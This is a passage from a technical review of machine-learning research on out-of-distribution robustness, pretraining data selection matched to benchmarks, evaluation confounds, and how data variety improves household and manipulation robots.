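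The two experiments are consistent if CLIP needs examples of a style but not examples of each object in that style. The 2023 pruning removed the closest matches but still left enough sketches to cover the style, so CLIP could learn how sketches represent things. The 2024 filter ended that coverage by removing nearly all sketches, and most of the advantage disappeared. The proportion of renditions seems to matter much less than coverage. The random LAION sample had an estimated 8% to 14% renditions and scored within about three points of the set with 28%. The sample's many ambiguous images may have helped, however.

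Adding more photographs didn't make up for the lack of renditions in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with datasets of 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, a model trained only on photographs scored about 40% as high on most rendition tests as a model trained on an equally large random LAION sample. However, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions in their training data to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

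Renditions also don't explain all of CLIP's robustness. On ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and a set of difficult photographs called ImageNet-A, the model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION samples. Something about LAION's natural images therefore gives CLIP an advantage over ImageNet-trained models on shifted photographs. It could be a wider range of viewpoints and backgrounds, which would fit Fang and colleagues' explanation, but the experiment didn't test this separately.

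### Dataset size and fine-tuning

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, give more credit to the quantity of data. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to recognise 100 ImageNet categories and averaged its accuracy on four shifted test sets. The average rose from 42% with about 120,000 training images to 51% with twice as many, 66% with ten times as many and 70% with twenty times as many.

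However, the larger training sets also had more sources, so size and coverage increased together. The first contained ImageNet-style photographs, the next added pictures from OpenImages, and the largest also included LAION and YFCC. A ResNet-50 trained on the standard ImageNet dataset, which has about as many images as the tenfold set, scored 95.6% on ordinary photographs of the 100 categories and 50.5% on the shifted sets. The network trained on the mixed sources scored 90.8% and 65.5%. The comparison isn't perfect, because ImageNet spreads its images over 1,000 categories and so has fewer pictures of the 100 in the test. But the ImageNet-trained network did better on ordinary photographs, so a shortage of relevant examples is unlikely to explain why it scored 15 points lower on the shifted sets.

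The "average robustness" that Feuer and colleagues report is also OOD accuracy, not adjusted for in-distribution accuracy. Their results are therefore compatible with the random-subset experiments, in which more data of the same kind raised OOD accuracy but kept models on the same line relating OOD to in-distribution accuracy.

Fine-tuning can remove a pretrained model's effective robustness, meaning its accuracy on out-of-distribution data beyond what its in-distribution accuracy predicts. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned networks on ImageNet after pretraining them on JFT, a dataset of 300 million images, and measured accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 after every pass through the training data. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose early in fine-tuning, peaked and then vanished by the end. Networks trained from random initial values never had a significant amount. The researchers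 tried several ways to preserve it, but none kept it high once the model had become highly accurate on ImageNet.

During fine-tuning, the pretrained networks' accuracy on the shifted set kept rising, but by less than the line predicted from their gains on ImageNet. Some effective robustness also remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. A plausible explanation for the shortfall is that fine-tuning gradually replaces what a network learned from varied pictures with features suited to ImageNet. At the peak of their effective robustness, the pretrained networks correctly classified about 10% of the examples that every other model got wrong. This supports the idea that models fall on the same line because they make the same mistakes.

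The fine-tuning experiments also complicate the claim that size never moves a model off the line. When Andreassen and colleagues pretrained on random fractions of JFT and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, larger fractions produced a higher peak in effective robustness, up to a plateau. Deeper and wider networks had higher peaks too. Taori's and Miller's groups had found no such effect of dataset size in their random-subset experiments. Size therefore seems to matter to effective robustness when a model moves from a broad dataset to a narrow one, at least until fine-tuning erases the difference.

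### Loss-to-loss curves in language models

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, applied the same method to language models, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). They measured log loss, for which lower is better, instead of accuracy. Loss changes more smoothly than accuracy, so it shows gradual improvement even when a model still chooses wrong answers. For each test question, they counted only the loss on the correct answer, with the question as context.

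For models of one design trained on one dataset, the losses on two collections of text follow a shifted power law, a formula that Brandfonbrener and colleagues had proposed in 2024:

L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x is the loss on general text such as web pages, and L_y is the loss on a test or another collection of text. E_x and E_y are estimates of the lowest losses that models of this kind could reach with unlimited parameters and data. K and κ determine the slope and bend of the curve. For example, let E_x = 0.6, E_y = 0.9, K = 2 and κ = 1.5. A checkpoint with a loss of 1.0 on general text then has a predicted test loss of 0.9 + 2 × 0.4^1.5 ≈ 1.41. If more training lowers the loss on general text to 0.85, the predicted test loss falls to 1.15, which is another point on the same curve.

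Mayilvahanan and colleagues first fitted E_x and E_y from how each loss falls as parameters and training text increase, then fitted K and κ. The formula described most of the results well, except for some checkpoints from early in training, when losses were high. It worked even on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions on which the models never did better than guessing, so a good fit doesn't mean that a model can do the task.

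They then changed one factor at a time to see which changes moved the curve. They trained two kinds of network, Llama and Mamba, with between 59 million and 420 million parameters. Llama is a transformer, which uses all the earlier words in its context to predict the next one. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. Each network was trained on one of three datasets: FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages; C4, a general collection of web text; or a version of The Pile, a mixture of many sources, without its copyrighted parts. The researchers also included existing models with up to 20 billion parameters, most of them trained on The Pile.

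The effect of each change was measured as the area between the curves before and after it, with loss in bits per byte of text. Changing the training data gave an area of 0.22. Changing the architecture, model size, context length or optimisation settings gave 0.02 each, and changing the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, gave 0.01. The measurement covered losses from 0 to 2, so changing the data moved the curve by about 0.11 bits per byte on average, compared with about 0.01 for the architecture. Even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted the curve slightly.

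The table below shows test losses for the largest Llama and Mamba models in the study, after training on about 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). MMLU contains exam questions, ARC-Easy contains school science questions, and HellaSwag and PIQA are about everyday situations. The average also includes ARC-Challenge.

| Training data | Network | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of five tests |
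|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.24 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.14 | 5.27 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 3.88 |
| The Pile | Llama | 4.46 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 4.51 | 6.07 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 4.70 |
| C4 | Llama | 5.33 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 5.04 | 6.34 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 4.75 |

FineWeb-Edu gave much lower losses on exam questions, but C4 gave the lowest losses on both tests about everyday situations. This pattern fits the argument for matching, because educational pages are presumably more like exams than like descriptions of daily life.

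Llama and Mamba usually had very similar losses. After training on FineWeb-Edu, however, Mamba's loss on ARC-Easy was 0.46 lower than Llama's, even though both had a loss of 2.90 on new text from the training dataset. That gap is nearly as large as the 0.52 difference between Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on C4. With the other two datasets, Llama did slightly better than Mamba on ARC-Easy. Averages over several tests hide some of these differences.

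The design of the comparison also somewhat favours data. The main graphs place Mamba and Llama models trained on C4 and The Pile by their loss on FineWeb-Edu text, shown on the horizontal axis, but this text is in-distribution only for models trained on FineWeb-Edu. Changing the training data therefore changes how familiar a model is with the text on both axes, whereas changing the architecture does not. The researchers found the same pattern with C4 on the horizontal axis, so the main result didn't depend on choosing FineWeb-Edu. But they had no pairs of in-distribution and OOD test sets like those available for ImageNet, so their curves measure something broader than robustness to a particular shift.

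### Exceptions to the line

Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise developers to choose training data for the performance they want and architecture for efficiency. Efficiency still matters for OOD performance. If one architecture reaches a lower training loss than another with the same computation, its test loss will usually be lower too. Similarly, a larger model can do better on unfamiliar inputs by moving along the line. Someone deciding which model to deploy should generally care more about its error rate in use than about its effective robustness.

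Llama and Mamba may also be too similar in their inductive biases to represent architectures in general. Both learn to predict the next token by the same kind of gradual adjustment. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raise this possibility, although they think it unlikely that other architectures would change the result much. They also report that some ready-made models were off the curve, possibly because they used the same parameters to read and predict tokens. And they cite a 2024 paper by Saunshi and colleagues in which gradually adding layers during training changed the relation between loss and accuracy on tests.

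The light-insensitive layer in Lengyel and colleagues' day-and-night experiment is a clearer exception. With the same training photographs, it helped far more at night than by day, a difference that a general improvement in accuracy would be unlikely to produce. Its designers knew which shift to expect, whereas the comparison between Llama and Mamba involved no architectural bias aimed at a particular shift.

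Feuer and colleagues also dispute the claim that architecture has little effect on robustness. They compared VGG-16, an older convolutional network, with VOLO, a newer transformer, both trained only on ImageNet's photographs. Averaged over four kinds of shift, VOLO scored about 68% and VGG-16 about 37%. Part of that difference is expected because VOLO is also much better at classifying ordinary photographs. But they found that the gain under shift was out of proportion to the gain in ordinary accuracy, and that some newer architectures no longer fit the old trend between the two accuracies on every test set.

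For many datasets there is no line at all. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 image classifiers with nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet. They used 172 pairs of training and shifted test sets, drawn from tasks such as recognising animals in camera-trap pictures, tumours in tissue slides and passengers in car seats. They found four typical patterns:

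- In some pairs, OOD accuracy rose steadily with in-distribution accuracy, as on the ImageNet tests.
- In others, models had nearly the same in-distribution accuracy, often close to 100%, but very different OOD accuracies. The points formed a vertical line.
- Sometimes OOD accuracy was close to zero for every model, however well it did in distribution. The points formed a horizontal line.
- In the rest, the two accuracies had little or no relation.

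Effective robustness is not a useful measure without a trend to compare against. In the vertical pattern, models with the same training data and in-distribution accuracy can still have different OOD results. Wenzel and colleagues considered whether the training task was too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If so, the same networks should have performed best across datasets, but the ranking seemed largely random. Small differences in a network's starting point or training settings may therefore determine which of several equally good solutions it finds.

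They never found a pair in which better in-distribution accuracy systematically went with worse OOD accuracy. Improving a model on familiar inputs was therefore reasonable on average, even where the two accuracies didn't follow a linear trend. But a network's accuracy on ImageNet's shifted test sets, which was almost perfectly correlated with its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, added little information about how it would cope with shifts in other tasks after fine-tuning.

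Architecture made a modest difference in Wenzel and colleagues' averages. A vision transformer, ViT-B, and a convolutional network, ResNet-50, both had an in-distribution error rate of 12.4%, but their out-of-distribution error rates were 38.4% for ViT-B and 40.6% for ResNet-50. The transformer's effective robustness was therefore about two points higher. However, ViT-B had also been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, so the difference may come from data. Wenzel and colleagues did not draw a firm conclusion about architecture because each architecture came with its own pretraining procedure.

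Among the measurements tested, accuracy on other shifted datasets from the same task best predicted accuracy on a given shifted dataset. It was a better predictor than in-distribution accuracy, and a much better one than tests on artificially blurred or noisy pictures.

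## Choosing pretraining data that resembles the target tasks

Developers of language models can collect far more web text than they can train on, so they have to choose which pages to keep. One way to match training data to deployment is to keep the pages that most resemble the model's target tasks. In theory, importance weights give the right proportions, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an entire web page, and developers seldom know the deployment inputs in advance. In practice, they use a simplified measure of resemblance to compare pages with a sample of target text, often questions from the benchmarks they will use to test the model.

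### Matching by subject and by vocabulary

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, tested whether a broadly trained model still benefits from more pretraining on text from a particular field. They took RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on 160 gigabytes of English text, and continued its pretraining on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews. They then fine-tuned each version on two classification tasks from the same field. The average score on the eight tasks rose from about 81 to 84 out of 100. When they used text from an unrelated field instead, such as news for the computer science tasks, the average fell to about 80, so extra text alone didn't explain the gain.

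The benefit was largest where the new field's text was very different from RoBERTa's original training text. The score for classifying the purpose of citations in computer science papers, whose vocabulary overlapped little with the original text, rose from 63.0 to 75.4. RoBERTa had already trained on news, and its score for sorting news articles by topic stayed at 93.9.

Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, automated the choice of text. Their method counts words and pairs of adjacent words in the target text and in a large pool of documents, then uses the frequencies to estimate each document's importance weight. If a phrase is 20 times as common in the target text as in the pool, each occurrence multiplies the document's weight by 20. The method then samples documents with probabilities proportional to their weights. On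 the same eight tasks, RoBERTa averaged 83.8 after further training on the selected text, 82.6 after training on a random selection and 83.5 after training on the collections Gururangan and colleagues put together by hand. Training on text selected for the least suitable of the other tasks lowered scores by 6% on average.

However, similar vocabulary is not always enough. In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) trained small models from scratch on text chosen by Xie and colleagues' method, and on text chosen by a classifier that recognises target-like writing. Neither method reliably beat random selection on two of the four target tasks. One of these two was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Both methods mostly selected prose that resembled the passages, but the text that improved performance was more likely to contain questions and answers, in formats unlike SQuAD's.

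Engstrom and colleagues instead estimated how much each piece of text would lower a model's loss on the target tasks, and kept the pieces with the largest predicted effect. They selected text using three target tasks and tested the resulting models on a wider range of others. These models performed as well as models trained with twice the computation on randomly selected text. Some of the most useful text looked like nonsense to people. The researchers assumed that each piece of text has the same effect whatever else is in the training set. That can't be exactly true, but the method evidently worked well enough.

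### Benchmark-targeted ranking

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, returned to similarity with a finer measure. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), has three steps:

1. The researchers take more than 14,000 benchmark examples, each consisting of a question and its answer, and a sample of 10 million web documents. An embedding model converts every text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content receive similar lists.
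2. For each benchmark example, they rank all 10 million documents by similarity. A document's score is its best rank for any example.
3. They train a small, fast classifier to distinguish the top 10% of these documents from the rest. They run it on the entire pool, which is over a thousand times larger than the sample, and keep the documents it scores highest, normally until these make up 10% of the pool's tokens.

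Taking the best rank lets a page about photosynthesis score highly because of one biology question, even though it is irrelevant to thousands of others. Averaging would favour pages vaguely related to everything. In a test with models of about 7 billion parameters, average benchmark accuracy was 62.2% with the best-rank rule, 58.2% with an averaging rule and 56.0% with unfiltered text.

To reach the top 10%, a document had to be among roughly the 200 closest to at least one example, out of the 10 million. Even these documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the example, where 1 means the same direction in the embedding space. BETR therefore selects text on related topics rather than near-copies of the questions.

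A more obvious method is to train a classifier to tell benchmark questions from web pages. That classifier was right 99.5% of the time, but a model trained on the text it selected reached an accuracy of only 59.7%. The classifier in BETR was right about 76% of the time and selected better text. Benchmark questions are probably easy to recognise by their format, so a classifier can separate them from web pages without learning which pages contain relevant knowledge.

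The researchers also checked whether leaked test questions could explain the gain. Using the benchmarks' test questions as targets, instead of the usual training questions, changed average accuracy by 0.1 points. Removing web passages that overlapped with the tests changed it by 0.2 points.

### How much computation it saves

To measure the effect at different sizes, the researchers trained 53 models on each of 11 datasets. The models had 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 billion to 152 billion tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The largest run therefore used about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and the researchers report results for roughly 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs.

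For each dataset and benchmark, they fitted a formula for the loss on the correct answers:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the lowest reachable loss, as in the loss-to-loss formula, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training set grow. A second curve converts this loss into accuracy. Using both curves, the researchers could estimate how much computation a model needs to reach a given accuracy on each dataset. The compute multiplier is the ratio of these estimates for two datasets.

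Averaged over ten benchmarks, models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much compute to match models trained on text selected by BETR. Models trained on text from DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing filter, needed 2.1 times as much. The figure for DCLM-Baseline was 1.8 in one pool of web text, DCLM-RefinedWeb, and 2.5 in another, Nemotron-CC. In each pool, BETR beat every rival filter on nine of the ten benchmarks.

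DCLM-Baseline also involves matching, so it is not a neutral comparison. It keeps pages that resemble popular explanations on Reddit and examples of chatbot instructions and answers, and its developers chose these reference texts by testing candidates on benchmarks. The multiplier of 2.1 therefore compares direct targeting with indirect targeting. The multiplier of 4.7 includes the benefit of removing text that is useless for almost any purpose.

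The savings varied a lot between tasks. In Nemotron-CC, the multiplier over unfiltered text was 10.4 on ARC-Easy, which has school science questions, but only 1.8 on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. The researchers suggest that selection helps most when particular documents contain most of the relevant information. A page on electric circuits helps with a question about circuits, while almost any well-written page gives practice in working out what pronouns refer to.

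A large compute multiplier can also correspond to a small difference in accuracy. After training on 1.4 trillion tokens from DCLM-RefinedWeb, 7-billion-parameter models averaged 63.3% accuracy with no filter, 64.8% with DCLM-Baseline and 66.5% with BETR. Selecting data with BETR can therefore reduce the compute needed for training, but it is unlikely to remove most of the remaining errors.

### The cost in breadth

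Selecting pretraining text to match one benchmark produces a model that does well on that benchmark but worse on others. A model trained on text selected for HellaSwag scored 61.5% on HellaSwag and 28.7% on MMLU's exam questions, where guessing gives 25%. A model trained on text selected for MMLU scored 50.8% on HellaSwag and 53.0% on MMLU. Selecting text for all ten benchmarks together avoided most of these losses on those benchmarks, but not on other tasks.

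The researchers tested this on 39 other benchmarks, including reading comprehension, arithmetic and logic puzzles. They also ran BETR with those 39 as its targets, which made the original ten the unfamiliar tasks. The table gives average accuracy for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Pool | Filter | Original ten benchmarks | Other 39 benchmarks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | None | 63.3% | 44.2% |
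| DCLM-RefinedWeb | DCLM-Baseline | 64.8% | 46.3% |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | BETR, targeting the ten | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | BETR, targeting the 39 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| Nemotron-CC | None | 64.9% | 45.0% |
| Nemotron-CC | DCLM-Baseline | 65.9% | 50.4% |
| Nemotron-CC | BETR, targeting the ten | 67.5% | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-CC | BETR, targeting the 39 | 66.6% | 50.6% |

In DCLM-RefinedWeb, targeting the ten benchmarks gave the best score on those ten but no improvement over unfiltered text on the other 39, so a developer who looked only at the ten would have chosen the wrong filter for general use. Targeting the 39 gave models that matched or slightly exceeded DCLM-Baseline on both sets.

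Breadth of targets mattered more than the apparent quality of the text. Accuracy on the original ten benchmarks stayed flat with up to five targets, then rose steadily as the number of targets grew to 39. Targeting text that resembled Wikipedia did no better than leaving the pool unfiltered, and targeting computer code from GitHub did worse.

The wider set still didn't cover every kind of task. On HellaSwag and PIQA, the two benchmarks about everyday situations, models trained on text selected for the 39 needed more computation than models trained on unfiltered text to reach the same accuracy, about twice as much on PIQA. The average over ten benchmarks doesn't show this loss.

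*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found a similar weakness in an independent test of BETR. Models of 1.34 billion parameters did well on the seven science and everyday-knowledge benchmarks used as targets. On LAMBADA, an untargeted task that asks for the last word of a passage, they scored 10 to 19 points below models trained on randomly selected text. On three other untargeted tasks, their scores were within 2.3 points of those models' scores. In the Apple researchers' own results, selecting text for SciQ, a set of science questions, also lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, from 71.2% to 57.9%.

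Other measures of similarity may reduce these losses. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compares texts by which neurons have the most influence when an existing language model processes them. Pretraining on the selected text raised average performance across six benchmarks by 4.9% over random selection, and the method outperformed two others when selecting for several targets at once. But these gains are again on the targeted benchmarks, so they don't show how much performance the method loses on other tasks.

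### How the best filter changes with size

Keeping 10% of the text is not the best choice for every model. The Apple researchers trained models on the top 3%, 10% and 30% of Nemotron-CC and on the whole pool, and fitted separate curves to each. The strictest filter was best for small amounts of computation, and looser filters overtook it as computation increased. They summarise the trend as

F = 0.00004 × C^0.25

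where F is the best percentage of tokens to keep and C is the number of FLOPs. Multiplying the computation by 16 therefore doubles the share of text worth keeping. The study gives the best of its four settings as 3% at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 10% at around 10²² and 30% at 10²³.

The 30% figure for 10²³ FLOPs is an extrapolation, because the largest run in this comparison used about 6 × 10²¹, roughly a seventeenth as much. The researchers also trained larger models with about 6 × 10²² FLOPs, but they used targeted data in those only at the 10% setting. The formula gives about 22% at 10²³ FLOPs, and 30% is the setting closest to that.

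Other results in the study suggest a slower change. In DCLM-RefinedWeb, the best fraction of data to keep also rose from 3% to 10%, but the forecast for 10²³ FLOPs was still 10%. When the researchers kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and increased only the training text, they found that the best fraction did not rise from 10% to 30% below 10²⁴ FLOPs. The evidence that larger training runs need less selective data is therefore fairly good, but the best percentage depends on the data pool and on whether the model grows with its training set.

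Even the top 3% of Nemotron-CC contains about 189 billion tokens, more than the longest run used, so no model had to train on the same text twice, and a shortage of text did not cause the shift. The researchers suggest that larger models can extract useful information from noisier and more varied text. Letey and colleagues found something comparable in much simpler linear tasks, where concentrating the pretraining data helped most when the data contained few distinct tasks.

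A shortage of closely matched text would give commercial developers a second reason to loosen the filter. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC is about 630 billion tokens, but developers now commonly train on more than 15 trillion. To reach 15 trillion, they would have to repeat the selected text about 24 times or accept text that matches less closely.

Close matching also seems to help small models most during mid-training, a stage in which developers mix specialised text with general text before fine-tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) tested several mixtures on models pretrained on C4. Mixtures helped more when their word frequencies were closer than C4's to those of the fine-tuning data. The correlation was 0.87 for models with 70 million parameters and weaker for larger ones. The weaker correlation could also mean that word frequencies are a worse measure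 of what larger models need.

### Benchmarks and real use

BETR matches pretraining data to benchmark questions rather than deployment inputs. If a benchmark differs from real use in format or range of subjects, a higher score may not bring a comparable benefit to users.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) examined how much training on the test task had affected comparisons between models. They use the term for applying knowledge of a benchmark's task during training, for example by adding multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data. They distinguish this from training on the test questions themselves and regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable. They compared 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about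 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones. The remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

Differences between families of models also mostly disappeared. Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 was ahead of Llama 2 and Pythia at any given amount of computation, and no Pythia model did better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed similar trends, and none did better than its pretraining computation would predict. Models still improved with more computation. The best accuracy available for a given amount of computation had risen since November 2023, but the adjustment shrank that gain to about a sixth of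 its original size.

Changing only the format of the questions had a similar effect. MMLU normally lists four answers and asks for a letter. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead measured which answer text a model assigned the highest probability, the newer models lost their advantage. On HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, which normally use answer texts, an advantage appeared only after the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options. Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain this pattern. The newer models had apparently improved at answering multiple-choice questions without gaining much knowledge.

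The adjustment has its own weaknesses. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the same model on different reasoning datasets can produce very different scores, so the comparison depends on which dataset the evaluator picks. The paper proposes adjusting with reinforcement learning instead, which needs no separate training set. Extensive fine-tuning on mathematics could also hide real differences in what models learned during pretraining. The MMLU result is more secure because changing the format, which involves no fine-tuning, led to the same conclusion.

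BETR's compute multipliers don't depend on choosing letters on MMLU, because the researchers scored answer texts when they fitted their curves, but its accuracy figures for 7-billion-parameter models do use the lettered format. After 140 billion tokens, a model trained on unfiltered DCLM-RefinedWeb text scored 27.4% on MMLU, close to guessing, while one trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 52.8%. After ten times as much training, the scores were 54.6% and 63.1%. Part of the early 25-point gap may reflect how soon each model learned the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that learning the format explains part of DCLM-Baseline's advantage more generally, since its filter favours text that resembles chatbot training data.

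Most people use models that developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions after pretraining. This fine-tuning could provide some of the same task training and reduce the advantage of targeted pretraining data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* didn't test whether its gains remain after fine-tuning, and it covered only English text. BETR could in principle use a sample of real user requests as its targets instead of benchmark questions. The sample would have to be broad, because the results on the other 39 benchmarks suggest that a model trained for a narrow set of requests would do worse on others.

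## Training on varied conditions when deployment inputs are not known in advance

A developer needs a sample of deployment inputs to match training data to them, and often has none. For example, a company that sells household robots can't collect demonstrations in every customer's kitchen beforehand. Reweighting the existing data won't help, because it doesn't include those kitchens. The company can instead train the robot in many different kitchens and hope that it learns what they have in common.

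Training on varied conditions helps because it rules out shortcuts. Suppose a robot is trained to pick up mugs in a kitchen where the mug is always the object nearest the sink. It could learn to pick up whatever is nearest the sink, and more demonstrations from that kitchen would not rule this out. But if the shortcut works in half of all kitchens and the robot trains in ten chosen at random, the chance that the shortcut works in all ten is 1 in 1,024.

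Another way to see this is to treat each kitchen, instead of each demonstration, as one example. If an average is estimated from M kitchens with K measurements in each, the variance of the estimate is B/M + W/(MK), where B is the variance between kitchens and W is the variance within a kitchen. With B = 1, W = 10, 8 kitchens and 50 measurements in each, the variance is 0.150. Doubling the measurements per kitchen lowers it only to 0.1375, while doubling the number of kitchens instead lowers it to 0.075. A robot learns something more complicated than an average, but its performance can follow a similar pattern. The argument also assumes that the training kitchens are a fair sample of the customers' kitchens, which a hundred kitchens in one apartment block would not be.

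### A household robot in unfamiliar homes

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, tested this approach in *π0.5* with two-armed robots on wheels. The π0.5 model is a transformer that receives camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "clean the bedroom". It first writes a smaller step, such as "pick up the pillow", and then produces the movements for that step. The researchers had about 400 hours of data from these robots doing chores in about 100 homes.

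That data made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from stationary robot arms in a wider range of homes, many kinds of robot in laboratories, and web pictures with captions, questions or marked objects. Much of the robot data also had labels for the smaller steps.

To measure the effect of variety, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on wheeled-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version had the same number of distinct training examples, so those with more locations had fewer from each. To save computation, the researchers first trained on other robots' actions, without any wheeled-robot data, and varied the locations only in the second stage. They tested the robots in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were absent from the training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket,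 and make a bed. The score was roughly the share of steps completed.

Scores generally rose with the number of training locations. A control model trained on data from the test homes did about as well as the version trained in 104 other locations. Broad coverage therefore made up for the lack of matching data, at least within the precision of the experiment.

Both models depended on the other data in the mixture. When Black and colleagues trained only on wheeled-robot data, performance was much worse, whether the data came from the 104 locations or from the test homes. A robot trained only on data from the test homes did worse than one trained on broader data that didn't include them. A plausible reason is that even a familiar room presents new situations, since the plates and clothes are never in quite the same positions. The successful model also learned from more than 104 homes, because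 the mixture included data from fixed arms in other homes.

The data sources helped with different kinds of unfamiliar input. Removing either the data from fixed arms in homes or the laboratory data lowered scores significantly, and removing both lowered them further. Removing the web data made no clear difference to the four chores in ten trials of each, but it made the robot much worse at picking up named objects from categories that the robot data lacked. Training in more locations helped more with new objects from familiar categories than with objects from unfamiliar ones.

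Black and colleagues also tested how much the model gained from writing down each step before acting. A version trained on the same data but tested without writing down the steps came second to the full model. A version trained without the step labels did significantly worse. Much of the benefit therefore came from the training data rather than from writing down the steps during the test.

In three real homes, the robots did about as well as in the mock rooms. They still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard to open. Sometimes a robot's arm hid the spill the robot was supposed to wipe, or the robot opened and closed a drawer repeatedly. Training in more varied homes might help with the handles, but when the arm hides the spill, the current image lacks the information the robot needs. For that problem, the researchers suggest giving the model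 more memory.

### Environments, objects and demonstrations

An earlier study, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024), measured how performance on a single task depends on the variety of the demonstrations. Robot arms learned to pour water into a mug and to place a computer mouse on its pad from demonstrations that people recorded with portable, hand-held grippers. In the main experiment, people recorded about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each. The researchers trained policies (networks that choose the robot's movements) on parts of this data. They tested each policy in eight new environments, with two new objects in each, and scored it from 0 to 1.

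Scores stopped improving at about 400 demonstrations with 8 environment-object pairs, 800 with 16, and 1,600 with 32. This is about 50 demonstrations per pair, which is roughly consistent with the formula for averages. Adding pairs continued to raise the score. When only the environments varied, having more of them helped even if the total number of demonstrations stayed the same.

Using several objects in each environment helped when there were few environments but made almost no difference when there were 16. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data in as many environments as possible, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each. They tried this on two new tasks, with 32 environments for each. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon. In new environments with new objects, the robots folded towels successfully in 87.5% of trials and unplugged chargers in 90%.

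The distance between a policy's score and a perfect 1 followed an approximate power law:

1 − score = β × X^α

X is the number of environment-object pairs, and β and α are fitted constants, with α negative. Each doubling of X therefore multiplies the remaining gap by the same factor. Lin and colleagues used the curve for the mouse task to predict that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 pairs. The policy trained on 32 pairs scored 0.933, a gap of 0.067. If 1,191 pairs would shrink that gap to 0.01, α is about −0.53, so halving the gap takes nearly four times as many pairs.

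The prediction extrapolates a long way from six data points, since 1,191 is 37 times the largest number tested. The formula also assumes that the gap can shrink to zero. The researchers recognised that some error might remain however many pairs they added, but had too few points to estimate it. If that error were 0.02, adding pairs would never raise the result to 0.99. They left the prediction for others to check.

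Besides varied demonstrations, the policies needed a pretrained vision network to perform well. Lin and colleagues processed camera pictures with DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large image collection. The water-pouring policy scored 0.90 with the largest of the three versions they tried, but only 0.03 with the same network without pretraining. It scored 0.81 and 0.66 with the smaller pretrained versions, so the vision network's size also mattered a good deal. Enlarging the part of the policy that generates movements did not help, as the small, medium and large versions scored 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83.

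Research from 2026 partly supports the law. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) trained 76 policies for throwing away rubbish and fetching drinks, using a box around the target object to show the robot what to handle. Performance improved as the number of training objects rose from 1 to 16. With 4 objects, halving the demonstrations clearly lowered the score for rubbish disposal, but with 16 it made almost no difference. The fitted curve matched the results only approximately. *RoboPocket* (2026), which presents a phone-based system for improving robot policies, treats the law as established and uses the mouse task to check the quality of its own data. But it collected demonstrations in only 32 environments, far too few to test the prediction of 1,191 pairs.

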